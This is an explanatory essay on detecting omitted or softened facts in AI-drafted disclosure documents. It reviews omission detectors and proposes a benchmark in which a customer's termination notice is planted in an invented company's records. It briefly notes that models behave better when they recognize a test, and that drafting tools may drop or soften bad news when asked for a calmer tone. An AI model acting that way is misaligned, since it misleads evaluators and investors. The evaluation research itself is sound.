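These scores are from models released in the first half of 2025, and current models probably do much better. Ordinary file-comparison software would also solve the task perfectly. A company can use it to compare successive drafts line by line, which would reveal every deletion, including that of Norvane's notice. The software can't compare a customer's letter with a paragraph that paraphrases it, so a person or a model still has to do that.

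### Asking a judge what is missing

The usual check on AI text is an LLM judge, a second model that reads the source and the draft and reports problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on notes of medical consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the note until it contained them. They then removed the main statement of one fact from each of 293 copies and added or altered something in 202 others.

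The eight designs varied in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how often it was asked. The judges ranked a copy with added or altered content below its intact version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For copies with omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

A real reviewer has only one version of a note, and the judges did no better when they had only one. One design flagged 42% of notes with omissions but also 32% of complete notes.

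Better instructions helped only a little. One judge's prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the detection rate slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions wrongly flagged about 12% of complete notes. An automatic search for better prompts did not reliably improve results.

Changing the task worked better. In one version, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step grades how serious it would be to omit each fact, and a model then checks whether the note includes each one. The system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure and let the model reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The single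 prompt cost a tenth as much per note, but it returned only a score, whereas the longer procedure identifies the missing fact.

Even the better of these missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Human reviewers may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in draft messages to patients. They caught about the same share of errors, so their low catch rate wasn't specific to omissions.

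Detection also depended on how the system used its results. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. Because one missing fact barely changes the completeness score, a threshold on that score caught far fewer omissions than the rule about critical facts did, at the same rate of false alarms. A company that monitored only its average completeness could therefore miss the omission of Norvane's notice.

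In 57 cases, the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The rule caught none of these omissions, and the single prompt caught four. Filings also repeat facts, so if Norvane's notice were missing from management's discussion but remained in a footnote to the accounts, a checker that searched the whole report would probably miss the omission.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dejl and colleagues, whose single prompt did best, but the two studies tested different things. Dejl and colleagues' prompt asked for a list of missing facts rather than a verdict, and the incomplete answers lacked one side of an open contradiction. Fox and colleagues removed one fact from a note that still contained dozens. A draft annual report that omits Norvane's notice is much more like that note.

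The scores were poor partly because most of the judges had no room to reason. Giving one of them that room raised its score on paired notes from 57% to 67%. A judge from Google's Gemini family, using one of the eight original prompts, also caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The detectors did worse on real notes from commercial products. False alarms rose to 22.4% for the rule and 44.2% for the single prompt, because real notes leave out many small things. A company would have to reset the thresholds using its own drafts.

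### Learning importance from past documents

Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, look for omissions without asking a language model what matters. Their tool, EmbedKDECheck, turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar words close together. It then uses anomaly detection to find parts of the source that lie far from anything in the summary. It takes little computing power, and they report satisfactory results on a French dataset that medical experts validated. But a passage can lie far from the summary without being important. For example, a canteen menu in the board papers would lie far from anything in the annual report.

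Lin and Welch used doctors' own summaries to measure which facts were important. They trained their detector, OmitEHR, on 5,000 hospital stays. A language model labeled each of 2.9 million sentences in the patients' records by whether the doctor's summary of the stay reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict these labels. For a new patient, this smaller model ranks the sentences in the record, and a language model checks whether the top 100 appear in the AI summary. Those that don't are candidate omissions.

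Two clinicians reviewed each system's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. For the comparison system, which used a language model to judge importance, the figures were 33% and 7%. OmitEHR cost 3 to 13 cents per summary.

This shows that many of the flags were useful, but not how many omissions the detector missed, because nobody read the full records to count them. It probably missed many, since the top 100 sentences contained, on average, only about 52% of those labeled important, and OmitEHR never checks the rest. The gap between the two clinicians' verdicts also shows how much the results depend on who decides what is meaningful.

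The equivalent for filings would train on a company's internal records and the reports it published from them. Data would be scarce, because a company that files four reports a year has only 80 examples after 20 years, and most of its old emails may be gone. A law firm or software vendor could combine records from many clients, if the clients agreed to share their most sensitive documents.

A more serious problem is that a detector trained on past filings would learn to repeat their omissions. Lin and Welch acknowledge that doctors' summaries have gaps, but doctors normally want the next doctor to know the bad news. Issuers have weaker reasons to be forthcoming. If a company has always reported customers' notices only as "customers may not renew", the detector will learn that notices don't belong in the report and will rank Norvane's letter near the bottom. In Chincholikar and Chawla's study,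 filings contained only general language for about nine in ten AI incidents. A detector trained on those filings couldn't tell which incidents were immaterial and which the companies should have disclosed.

When a company discloses a fact late or has to restate its accounts, a trainer could correct some of the labels by marking the earlier records as belonging in the report. This would still miss every omission that never came to light, and those may be the ones that companies were best at hiding.

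### What a conformal guarantee covers

None of these detectors has a guarantee about how much it will miss. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers.

Their method builds a summary by copying sentences from the source. A model scores each sentence for importance, and the summary keeps those above a threshold. The user chooses the share of important sentences to keep, called β, and the acceptable rate of failure, α. The guarantee is:

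probability (summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a company wants to keep every important sentence in 90% of documents, so β is 1 and α is 0.1. It starts with 100 documents in which experts have marked the important sentences. For each document, it finds the highest threshold that would still keep all the marked sentences. It then uses the tenth lowest of these 100 thresholds. That threshold keeps every important sentence in 91 of the 100 documents, and the chance that it will do so in a new one is 91 in 101, or just over 90%.

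The calculation assumes that the documents are exchangeable, which means roughly that the new document could just as well have been one of the 100. Uneventful reports from last year would not meet this assumption if the new report were written in a recession.

The guarantee is also an average over documents. If one report in 20 involved the loss of a major customer, the method could drop that fact every time and still meet its 90% target. The guarantee covers only the facts that experts marked as important, so the method may miss any they overlooked.

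On transcripts of earnings calls, the method's guarantee held on average, but the summaries stayed long. To keep 80% of the important sentences in 80% of calls, the best scoring model could remove only 37% of all sentences, although experts had marked just 10% as important. Simply asking GPT-4o mini to keep the required share produced shorter summaries, but only 55% to 70% of them met the target.

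The guarantee no longer holds once a model rewrites the copied sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues found that rewriting lost some important content, though it still did much better than asking for a summary directly. This is a serious limit for drafting, because sentences copied from emails have to be rewritten for an annual report.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, adapted the idea to rewritten medical summaries. Their system leaves the summary unchanged and shows a reviewer source sentences that look important and absent from it. At the settings they tested, they could be 95% confident that the system would miss, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions. But for the three sets of long documents, reviewers had to read 62% to 72% of all source sentences, and the system still missed at least one omission in most of those documents.

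In a small trial with three clinicians, the share of omissions that either the clinician highlighted or the system showed rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. This share includes omissions whether or not the clinicians fixed them. An automatic check of the edited summaries found similar improvements with and without the system.

### How many flags are right

An accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the facts it flags as missing. Suppose 2% of the facts that belong in a company's drafts are missing. The detector flags 90% of the missing facts (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the facts that are present (its specificity).

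Out of 10,000 facts, 200 are missing, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 facts that are present, which is 490 false alarms. Only 180 of its 670 flags are right, or about 27%.

| Change to the example | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Sensitivity rises from 90% to 100% | 29% |
| Specificity rises from 95% to 99% | 65% |
| Missing facts fall from 2% to 0.5% | 8% |

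Finding every missing fact makes the flags only slightly more reliable, because most false alarms come from the much larger number of facts that are present. For this reason, *From Tokens to Semantics* compares hallucination detectors at fixed limits on false alarms, from 1% to 15%. The last row implies that as a drafting tool gets better, its detector's flags become less reliable, and reviewers have more reason to ignore them.

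A detector whose flags are right 27% of the time may still be useful. For a draft that should contain 300 facts, it would raise about 20 flags, of which five or six would be right. If each flag took five minutes to check, a reviewer would find most of the missing facts in under two hours. This works only if each flag names a specific fact, because a general warning that something may be missing would leave the reviewer having to check the whole draft.

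The same arithmetic helps a company choose between the two detectors that Fox and colleagues built. If one draft in ten had an omission and their benchmark results carried over, about 50% of the flags from the rule on critical facts would be correct, compared with 40% for the single prompt, but the prompt would find 50% more omissions. A company with few reviewers might prefer the rule, and one about to sell shares should probably use both.

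### Softened facts

A detector that finds missing facts may still accept softened ones, and error categories from finance don't help much with this problem. *From Tokens to Semantics* has categories for dropped hedges and for lost scope, as when growth among retail clients in one region becomes growth in general, but none for adding doubt to a definite fact. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) sorts errors into wrong numbers, swapped names, contradictions and fabrications, so drafts B and C would both count as error-free.

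An entailment check can catch softening if it tests whether the draft entails the source, which makes it a completeness check. A faithfulness check tests whether the source entails the draft, which is why draft C can pass it. "May not renew" does not entail "will not renew", so the completeness check reports the notice as missing. If a draft instead changes "may acquire" to "will acquire", it passes the completeness check, because "will acquire" entails "may acquire", but fails the faithfulness check. A company has to run both checks to catch both changes.

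Nobody has compared these methods on softened filings, but their designs suggest what each would do with "Norvane may not renew":

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Pyramid or key-fact list | Depends on whether the annotator accepts a mention |
| Entailment from draft to source | Flags it |
| Questions and answers | Flags it if the question is whether Norvane will renew; passes it if the question is which customer might leave |
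| EmbedKDECheck | Probably passes it, because the wording is so similar |
| OmitEHR | Probably passes it, because it flags a source sentence only if the summary says nothing related |
| CARE | May flag it, because its scale includes partial coverage |
| LLM judge with an open question | May flag it as altered content, which judges detect better than omissions |
| Conformal extraction | Copies the original sentence or drops it; softening can occur only if a model rewrites the result |

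The strict entailment check looks best in this table, but it would also flag a lot of harmless editing. "About $84 million" does not entail "$84.2 million", so the check would flag the exact figure as missing whenever the draft rounded it. Reviewers would have to dismiss those flags along with the other false alarms.

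## Building an evaluation for omissions in disclosure drafts

To test whether a drafting tool would omit Norvane's letter, an evaluator has to start from the company's own records and compare many drafts with a list of the facts they should include. No one seems to have run a complete test of this kind, so the design below is a proposal, though researchers have already tried many of its parts.

### An invented company and its records

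The test needs a folder of internal records for a fictional company, including customer contracts, emails, board minutes, monthly accounts and last year's annual report. It also needs a public record, such as news stories and analysts' notes, because materiality depends partly on what investors already know. The drafting tool gets the folder and writes one section, such as management's discussion.

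Using a real company's records with the names removed would be cheaper, but models often recognize the company. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the names of companies and people in earnings call transcripts and asked a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to identify each company. The model gave the exact stock ticker for 66% of the transcripts. They also asked it to predict which companies would later restate (correct) their published accounts. It did almost as well with only a company's name and the date as with the masked transcript. A model drafting for a disguised real company could therefore draw on what it remembers of that company's later disclosures.

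An invented company's folder may look artificial, and models tend to behave better when they recognize a test. The folder should therefore be long and mostly dull. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested AI agents on real filings, nearly all for companies going public, and the median main document had about 112,000 words. The records behind such a filing would be longer still. A model can write most of the filler, but an accountant should check that the figures agree, because an accidental contradiction would add a bad fact that nobody had labeled.

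### Expert labels

Before anyone sees a draft, several securities lawyers and accountants each read the whole folder independently. They give each fact a weight of 5 if leaving it out would be a serious failure, 2 if investors should have it, 1 if it is useful detail, and 0 if it belongs elsewhere. They also record the rule that requires disclosure, such as Item 303 or the ban on half-truths.

Some facts are required only because of what else the draft contains. If a draft promotes a new contract, it may also have to mention that the customer can cancel. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, describes a similar rule in law exams. If a candidate has good reasons to decide that one issue fails, a later step that depended on it neither earns nor loses points. An evaluation could likewise count the cancellation right only in drafts that mention the contract. Norvane's notice would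 always count, because Item 303 requires it.

The experts will disagree, and the test should report by how much. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three junior analysts each judged the same 161 items, deciding whether passages in financial statements met particular international accounting rules. On average, two analysts agreed 65.8% of the time, or 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All three agreed on only 81 items. The items were unusually hard, since three AI models had already disagreed about them, so agreement on an ordinary folder would probably be higher.

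*PRBench* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with independent experts accepting 93.9% of the grading criteria that other experts had written for finance and law questions. Approving a sensible criterion is easier than thinking of it, so this figure is weak evidence of whether two lawyers would pick the same facts from a folder. Experts also make plain mistakes. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found errors in the expert grading schemes for 3 of 45 financial research questions.

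Lawyers and accountants may also apply a higher materiality threshold than investors would, so it would help to have some investors label a sample of the facts too. *Asymmetric Investor Materiality and the Effects of Disclosure* describes an experiment in which non-professional investors named lower thresholds than auditors typically use, and lower ones for bad news than for good. *Is Puffery Material to Investors?* similarly compared investors' survey answers about vague, optimistic corporate statements with judges' rulings that no reasonable investor could find such statements material.

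Expert labels are expensive. For each legal question, *LexRubric* (2026) paid three legal experts $44 to $74 apiece to work in turn on the grading scheme. Reading a company's entire folder would take days, so labeling a few companies well is more realistic than labeling hundreds.

### Pairs of files with one planted fact

The main experiment uses pairs of folders that differ in one fact. In one folder, Norvane gives notice in a letter of January 20 that it will not renew its contract. In the other, Norvane renews the contract for three years in a letter of the same length, in the same place in the folder. If the drafts from both folders describe Norvane in the same way, the notice of non-renewal did not affect the description.

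The evaluation needs the folder with the good news as a control. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on filings by 84 companies from SEC enforcement cases. In one task, every explanation management had given for its results was wrong, and the models called 97% to 100% of them misleading. Because that task had no control, a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%.

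The closest precedent for the pairs is the set that Karkehabadi and colleagues used to test a detector. They made 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary contained a certain fact. They then changed that fact in the source, for example from three quarters of schools performing well to two thirds, and measured how much this lowered the probability that a language model assigned to each summary. The probability should fall more for a summary that contains the fact.

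With up to three changes per fact, the method scored a random incomplete summary as more suspicious than a random complete one 76% to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Deleting unrelated text from the source gave results close to chance. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also changed the probabilities, and once the researchers subtracted this effect, the success rate fell to about 60%. A drafting test could copy this control by adding a third folder in which only the wording of the renewal letter differs. If rewording changed the drafts as much as the bad news did, the difference between the paired drafts would be weak evidence that the tool had used the notice.

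The pairs should also vary in the ways that earlier research suggests matter:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Position of the letter | Near the start of the folder, in the middle of a long email thread, in an attachment |
| Norvane's share of revenue | 4%, 15%, 41% |
| Instructions to the tool | Neutral, no longer than last year, calmer in tone |

This makes 27 combinations. With two folders for each and 20 drafts per folder, the tool would write 1,080 drafts. Zhang and colleagues' agents cost $1 to $10 per task to review and revise a filing. At similar prices, the drafts would cost roughly $1,100 to $10,800. The expert labels would probably cost more.

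The experts have to weight the letter separately at each customer size. A company can reasonably leave out the loss of a customer that brings in 4% of revenue, so a good tool should mention Norvane more often as its share of revenue grows. The test also needs other kinds of bad news, such as a loan condition the company is about to break, and more sensitive subjects, such as a bribery investigation.

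### Stated, softened or absent

Graders mark each fact in a draft as stated, softened or absent. The middle grade is likely to be the least reliable. In *SECQUE*, Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers to questions about SEC filings as correct, partly correct or wrong. They ran it five times per answer and combined the results. When it judged an answer fully correct, human experts agreed about 90% of the time. Across all three grades, it matched the experts only 75% of the time, and it was worse at separating partly correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions on which automatic judges disagreed, and GPT-4o is an old model, so a current judge should do better.

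According to *SoK*, graders agree more often on yes-or-no verdicts than on partial credit, partly because simpler labels discard information. An evaluation could get the middle grade from two yes-or-no questions, though this has not yet been tested on filings. The first is whether the draft mentions the fact at all, and the second is whether a reader would learn its full size and certainty. If only the first answer is yes, as with "Norvane may not renew," the fact is graded as softened.

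A model can do much of the grading if it has the experts' list. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving an LLM judge a structured grading scheme raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.63, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges grading research reports agreed on 81% of verdicts about core criteria and 74% about minor ones.

People should therefore check every grade for a weight-5 fact. With three such facts in each of 1,080 drafts, that means 3,240 checks, or 54 hours at a minute each. The checkers shouldn't know which instructions the tool received, since they might look harder for softening in the drafts that were supposed to sound calm.

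### The weighted score

A stated fact earns a credit of 1, a softened one 0.5 and an absent one 0. The score is:

score = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose ten facts belong in the draft, three with a weight of 5, three with a weight of 2 and four with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 15 + 6 + 4 = 25.

| Draft | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| One weight-5 fact softened | 95% | 90% |
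| One weight-5 fact absent | 90% | 80% |
| All four weight-1 facts absent | 60% | 84% |

Without weights, a draft that omits Norvane's notice scores far higher than one that omits four minor details. Weighting narrowly reverses the order, but the reversal depends on the weights chosen. Omitting the four details loses 4 points, so the notice must weigh more than 4 for its omission to lower the score further. If the top weight were 3, the draft without the notice would score 84% and the draft without the details 79%.

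No formula can settle what the weights should be. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets, combines its criteria with a fixed formula, but finance experts set the constants by judgment. In *FinAutoRubric*, an answer that retrieved only a company's base revenues would have earned 12.4 points under one grading scheme and none under another. Whoever runs the test should publish the grade for every fact, so that others can apply their own weights.

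The half credit for softening is just as debatable. Softening a fact can create more liability than omitting it, which is a good argument for giving it no credit. The score with the softened notice would then fall from 90% to 80%, and the test could report both figures.

### The share of drafts that miss a top fact

An average score can hide how often drafts fail in a serious way. Suppose a filing has 30 facts of weight 5, meaning that omitting any one of them would be a serious failure, and the tool misses each of them 2% of the time. Drafts then include 98% of these facts on average. But if the misses are independent, only about 55% of drafts (0.98^30) include all 30, and the other 45% omit at least one.

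| Miss rate per fact | Drafts that miss at least one of 30 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.17% | 5% |

Omissions in real drafts are unlikely to be independent. If each draft should contain 30 material facts and 2% of all facts are omitted, the share of drafts with at least one omission could range from 2%, if the omissions all occur in the same drafts, to 60%, if no draft has more than one. The test should therefore count the drafts with omissions directly and report their share next to the weighted score.

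In Zhang and colleagues' results, success falls quickly when every item has to be right. Their best system met 28.0% of the individual requirements from past SEC reviews, but it met every requirement in only 5.0% of review rounds, and in all rounds for only 2 of 96 companies.

A tool can also pass a small test without a miss and still omit facts from many drafts. A tool with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 300 independent trials without a miss about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no misses in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. At that rate, up to a quarter of drafts with 30 top facts could be missing at least one. To show with the same confidence that no more than 5% of such drafts would miss one, the tester would need about 1,750 trials without a miss, assuming independence.

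The trials also have to vary enough. If the tool writes 300 drafts from one folder, the tester learns a lot about that letter in that folder and much less about other bad news. Comparing two good tools takes even more trials. The tester would need about 1,100 for each tool to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% miss rate from a 4% one.

### A penalty for padding

A tool could score 100% by copying the entire folder into the draft. Readers might then overlook Norvane's letter, the kind of problem Justice Marshall feared, so the score should penalize facts that don't belong. In *PRBench*, experts gave criteria weights from −10 to 10, and an answer could lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

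For disclosure drafts, the penalty could be 0.1 points for each immaterial (weight-0) fact beyond the first ten. A draft with all ten facts from the example and 40 immaterial ones would lose 3 of its 25 points and score 88%. Standard wording that the law requires would be exempt.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a tool should be that a fact is material before including it. Suppose the allowance is used up and the tool is unsure whether a fact has a weight of 5 or 0. With a penalty of 0.1 points, including the fact raises the expected score if the chance that it is material is more than about 2%. With a penalty of 1 point, that threshold rises to about 17%. A small penalty seems better to begin with, because an editor can cut an immaterial sentence but can't restore a fact that isn't in the draft.

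### Human drafters and human readers

A tool that omits a top fact in 10% of its drafts could be doing worse or better than people do. For comparison, experienced securities lawyers should draft the same section from the same folder, with the same instructions and no AI. Another group should edit the tool's drafts, since this is closer to how companies work. Graders would not know who wrote each draft. People are too slow to write 1,080 drafts, but 40 or 50 would be enough to reveal a large difference.

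Another experiment would test whether the omissions matter to readers. Lee and colleagues measured decision flips only in models. A test with people has to compare separate groups, because a reader who has seen the full version can't forget it. One group would read a draft without Norvane's notice, another would read the same draft with the notice restored, and a third would read it with an immaterial fact of the same length added instead. Each reader would then decide whether to buy the shares.

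If the notice reduced the share of buyers from 60% to 45%, the test would need about 170 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both professional and ordinary investors should take part, since their thresholds may differ. The experiment should only supplement the experts' labels, because a fact can be material without changing anyone's decision.

### Hindsight, disagreement and writing to the test

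Using an invented company largely keeps hindsight out of the experts' judgments, because the company has no later share price. The experts see only records dated before the filing and have to judge probability and magnitude as management would have. This matters because a fact's importance often becomes clear only later. Norvane's notice, for example, looks decisive after the share price has collapsed, but the people drafting in February couldn't know that it would collapse.

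The experts also have to judge each fact against the whole record. Akasukpe and colleagues' labels apply to one passage at a time, so "not complied" can mean the required information is elsewhere in the report. Labeling Norvane's letter without the rest of the folder would create a similar problem, because a signed contract with a replacement customer could make the loss much less important. So the experts should also recheck the other facts' weights after someone plants a new one.

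Disagreement between experts is a more serious objection, because materiality is unclear in the law itself. *The Reasonable Investor of Federal Securities Law* recounts how critics of the "reasonable investor" standard have long complained that it creates uncertainty, while its defenders warn that fixed rules would miss too much. The test can't be more certain than the law, but it can show how much the disagreement affects the result. If one expert gives the missing fact in the ten-fact example a weight of 5 and another gives it 1, the draft scores 80% by the first expert's weights and 95% by the second's. Publishing that range is more honest than averaging the weights. The count of spoiled drafts could then use only the facts that most experts gave a 5.

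Developers may also tune their tools to pass the test. Zhang and colleagues raised their agents' score without changing the model by giving them written guidance based on earlier graded cases. The share of requirements met rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. Most of the gain came from better revisions, since the share of requirements discovered rose only from 35.5% to 36.9%. The gain could reflect real learning, but a developer who saw the grades for every test file could also write guidance that worked only on those files.

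To keep developers from tuning their tools to the test, the testers should hide at least half the files and release only total scores for them. The hidden files should contain kinds of bad news that the public ones don't. If only the names and figures differed, a developer could still prepare a tool for the kinds in the public files, such as lost customers. If a tool does much better on the public files than on the hidden ones, its developer has probably tuned it to them. The testers would also have to replace the hidden files from time to time, because a developer can learn something from repeated total scores.

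### What existing data can supply

Several public datasets concern missing or misleading disclosures. None includes a company's full internal records, but they can help testers choose realistic facts to plant.

SEC comment letters are probably the most useful source. SEC staff send them when they want a company to change or explain something in a filing, and the company's reply and amended filing often supply what was missing. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed 380 rounds of these reviews, with 6,099 separate requirements. In one, a company had reported a $1.5 billion rise in revenue without separately quantifying what its acquisitions had contributed. The facts it later supplied showed that one acquisition, Pacific Union, had brought in $362.6 million, or 15% of that year's revenue. A tester could put a similar fact, with new names and figures, in the invented company's folder and see whether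 the tool includes it without being asked.

The letters cover only gaps that SEC staff noticed from outside the company. The staff could not have asked about Norvane's letter unless something in the filing hinted at it. The end of a review also does not prove that a filing is complete, so Zhang and colleagues did not use the final versions as examples of complete filings. All but two of their 380 tasks concern registration statements, so they provide little evidence about annual reports. Public letters may also be in a model's training data.

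Restatements are better for finding realistic accounting problems than for labeling omissions. They show what a company got wrong, because investors can compare the original accounts with the corrected ones. But a wrong figure is different from a missing fact, most restatements correct errors rather than fraud, and managers may not have known about the error when they first reported. Restatements can also be hard to match to other disclosures. Efe and colleagues started with 8,903 notices that earlier accounts were unreliable but could match only 109 to suitable earnings calls.

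Enforcement cases provide clearer evidence that a company misled investors. In another part of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, models saw 294 passages that the researchers had labeled misleading, and recognized between 4% and 25% of them. These low rates are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the models saw only the passage, which didn't contain the omitted fact. A tester could use the enforcement record to reconstruct the missing fact and include it in the folder given to the model.

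Checklists of accounting rules can supply the list of required items, but they can expose only pure omissions, not half-truths. Akasukpe and colleagues drew on 3,489 paragraphs of international accounting standards and labeled 19,998 pairs of a rule and a passage. More than half of the labels come from agreement among three AI models, and no human checked them.

| Source | What it can supply | What it lacks |
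|---|---|---|
| SEC comment letters | Requests for missing information, often with the fact the company later gave | Gaps the staff couldn't see |
| Restatements | Original and corrected accounts | Proof that the company knew |
| Enforcement cases | Misleading passages and what the company concealed | Comparable passages that are not misleading |
| Accounting checklists | Required items | Half-truths, and labels for whole reports |

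The question sets from Jiang et al. and Ben Yoash et al. are less useful for evaluating omissions in disclosure drafts, because the model can see from each question what to look for.

### A smaller version before filing

A company about to file could run a reduced version of this evaluation in a few days. Someone outside the drafting team who hasn't read the draft would ask the heads of sales, legal, finance and operations for the worst news since the last report, and check their answers against contracts and board minutes. They would then list the 20 or 30 most important facts, each with its source, and the company's lawyer and chief accountant would weight them separately. Where the two disagree about a fact, they should discuss it before filing.

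The reviewer then marks each fact as stated, softened or absent. At three minutes per fact, 30 facts take an hour and a half. A model can help if it checks one fact at a time. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) prompted a model to cite the relevant lines, then answer yes or no to whether a document fully met a single requirement. The same format would work for the company's own list, and the reviewer could easily check a "yes" against the cited lines.

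A broader AI review could look for problems that aren't on the list. Zhang and colleagues told their reviewing agent to check, among other things, for risks described as hypothetical after the event has happened and for statements that differ between sections. The agent found little more than a third of what the SEC's staff had asked for, so a draft could pass this kind of review and still be incomplete.

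The company can also test the tool itself by replacing a routine customer letter in a copy of the folder with an invented notice of termination, then generating 20 drafts with its usual instructions and 20 with a request for a calmer tone. Even if none of the first 20 drafts missed the notice, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, so the test would expose only a very unreliable tool. The copy has to stay separate from the real records, or the invented notice could end up in the filing.

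If the tool often misses the notice, the company should fix the process or draft that section by hand, because filing anyway could later look reckless. The reviewer should also repeat the check on the version the executives will sign, including any opening summary, since someone may have asked for a calmer draft after the first check.
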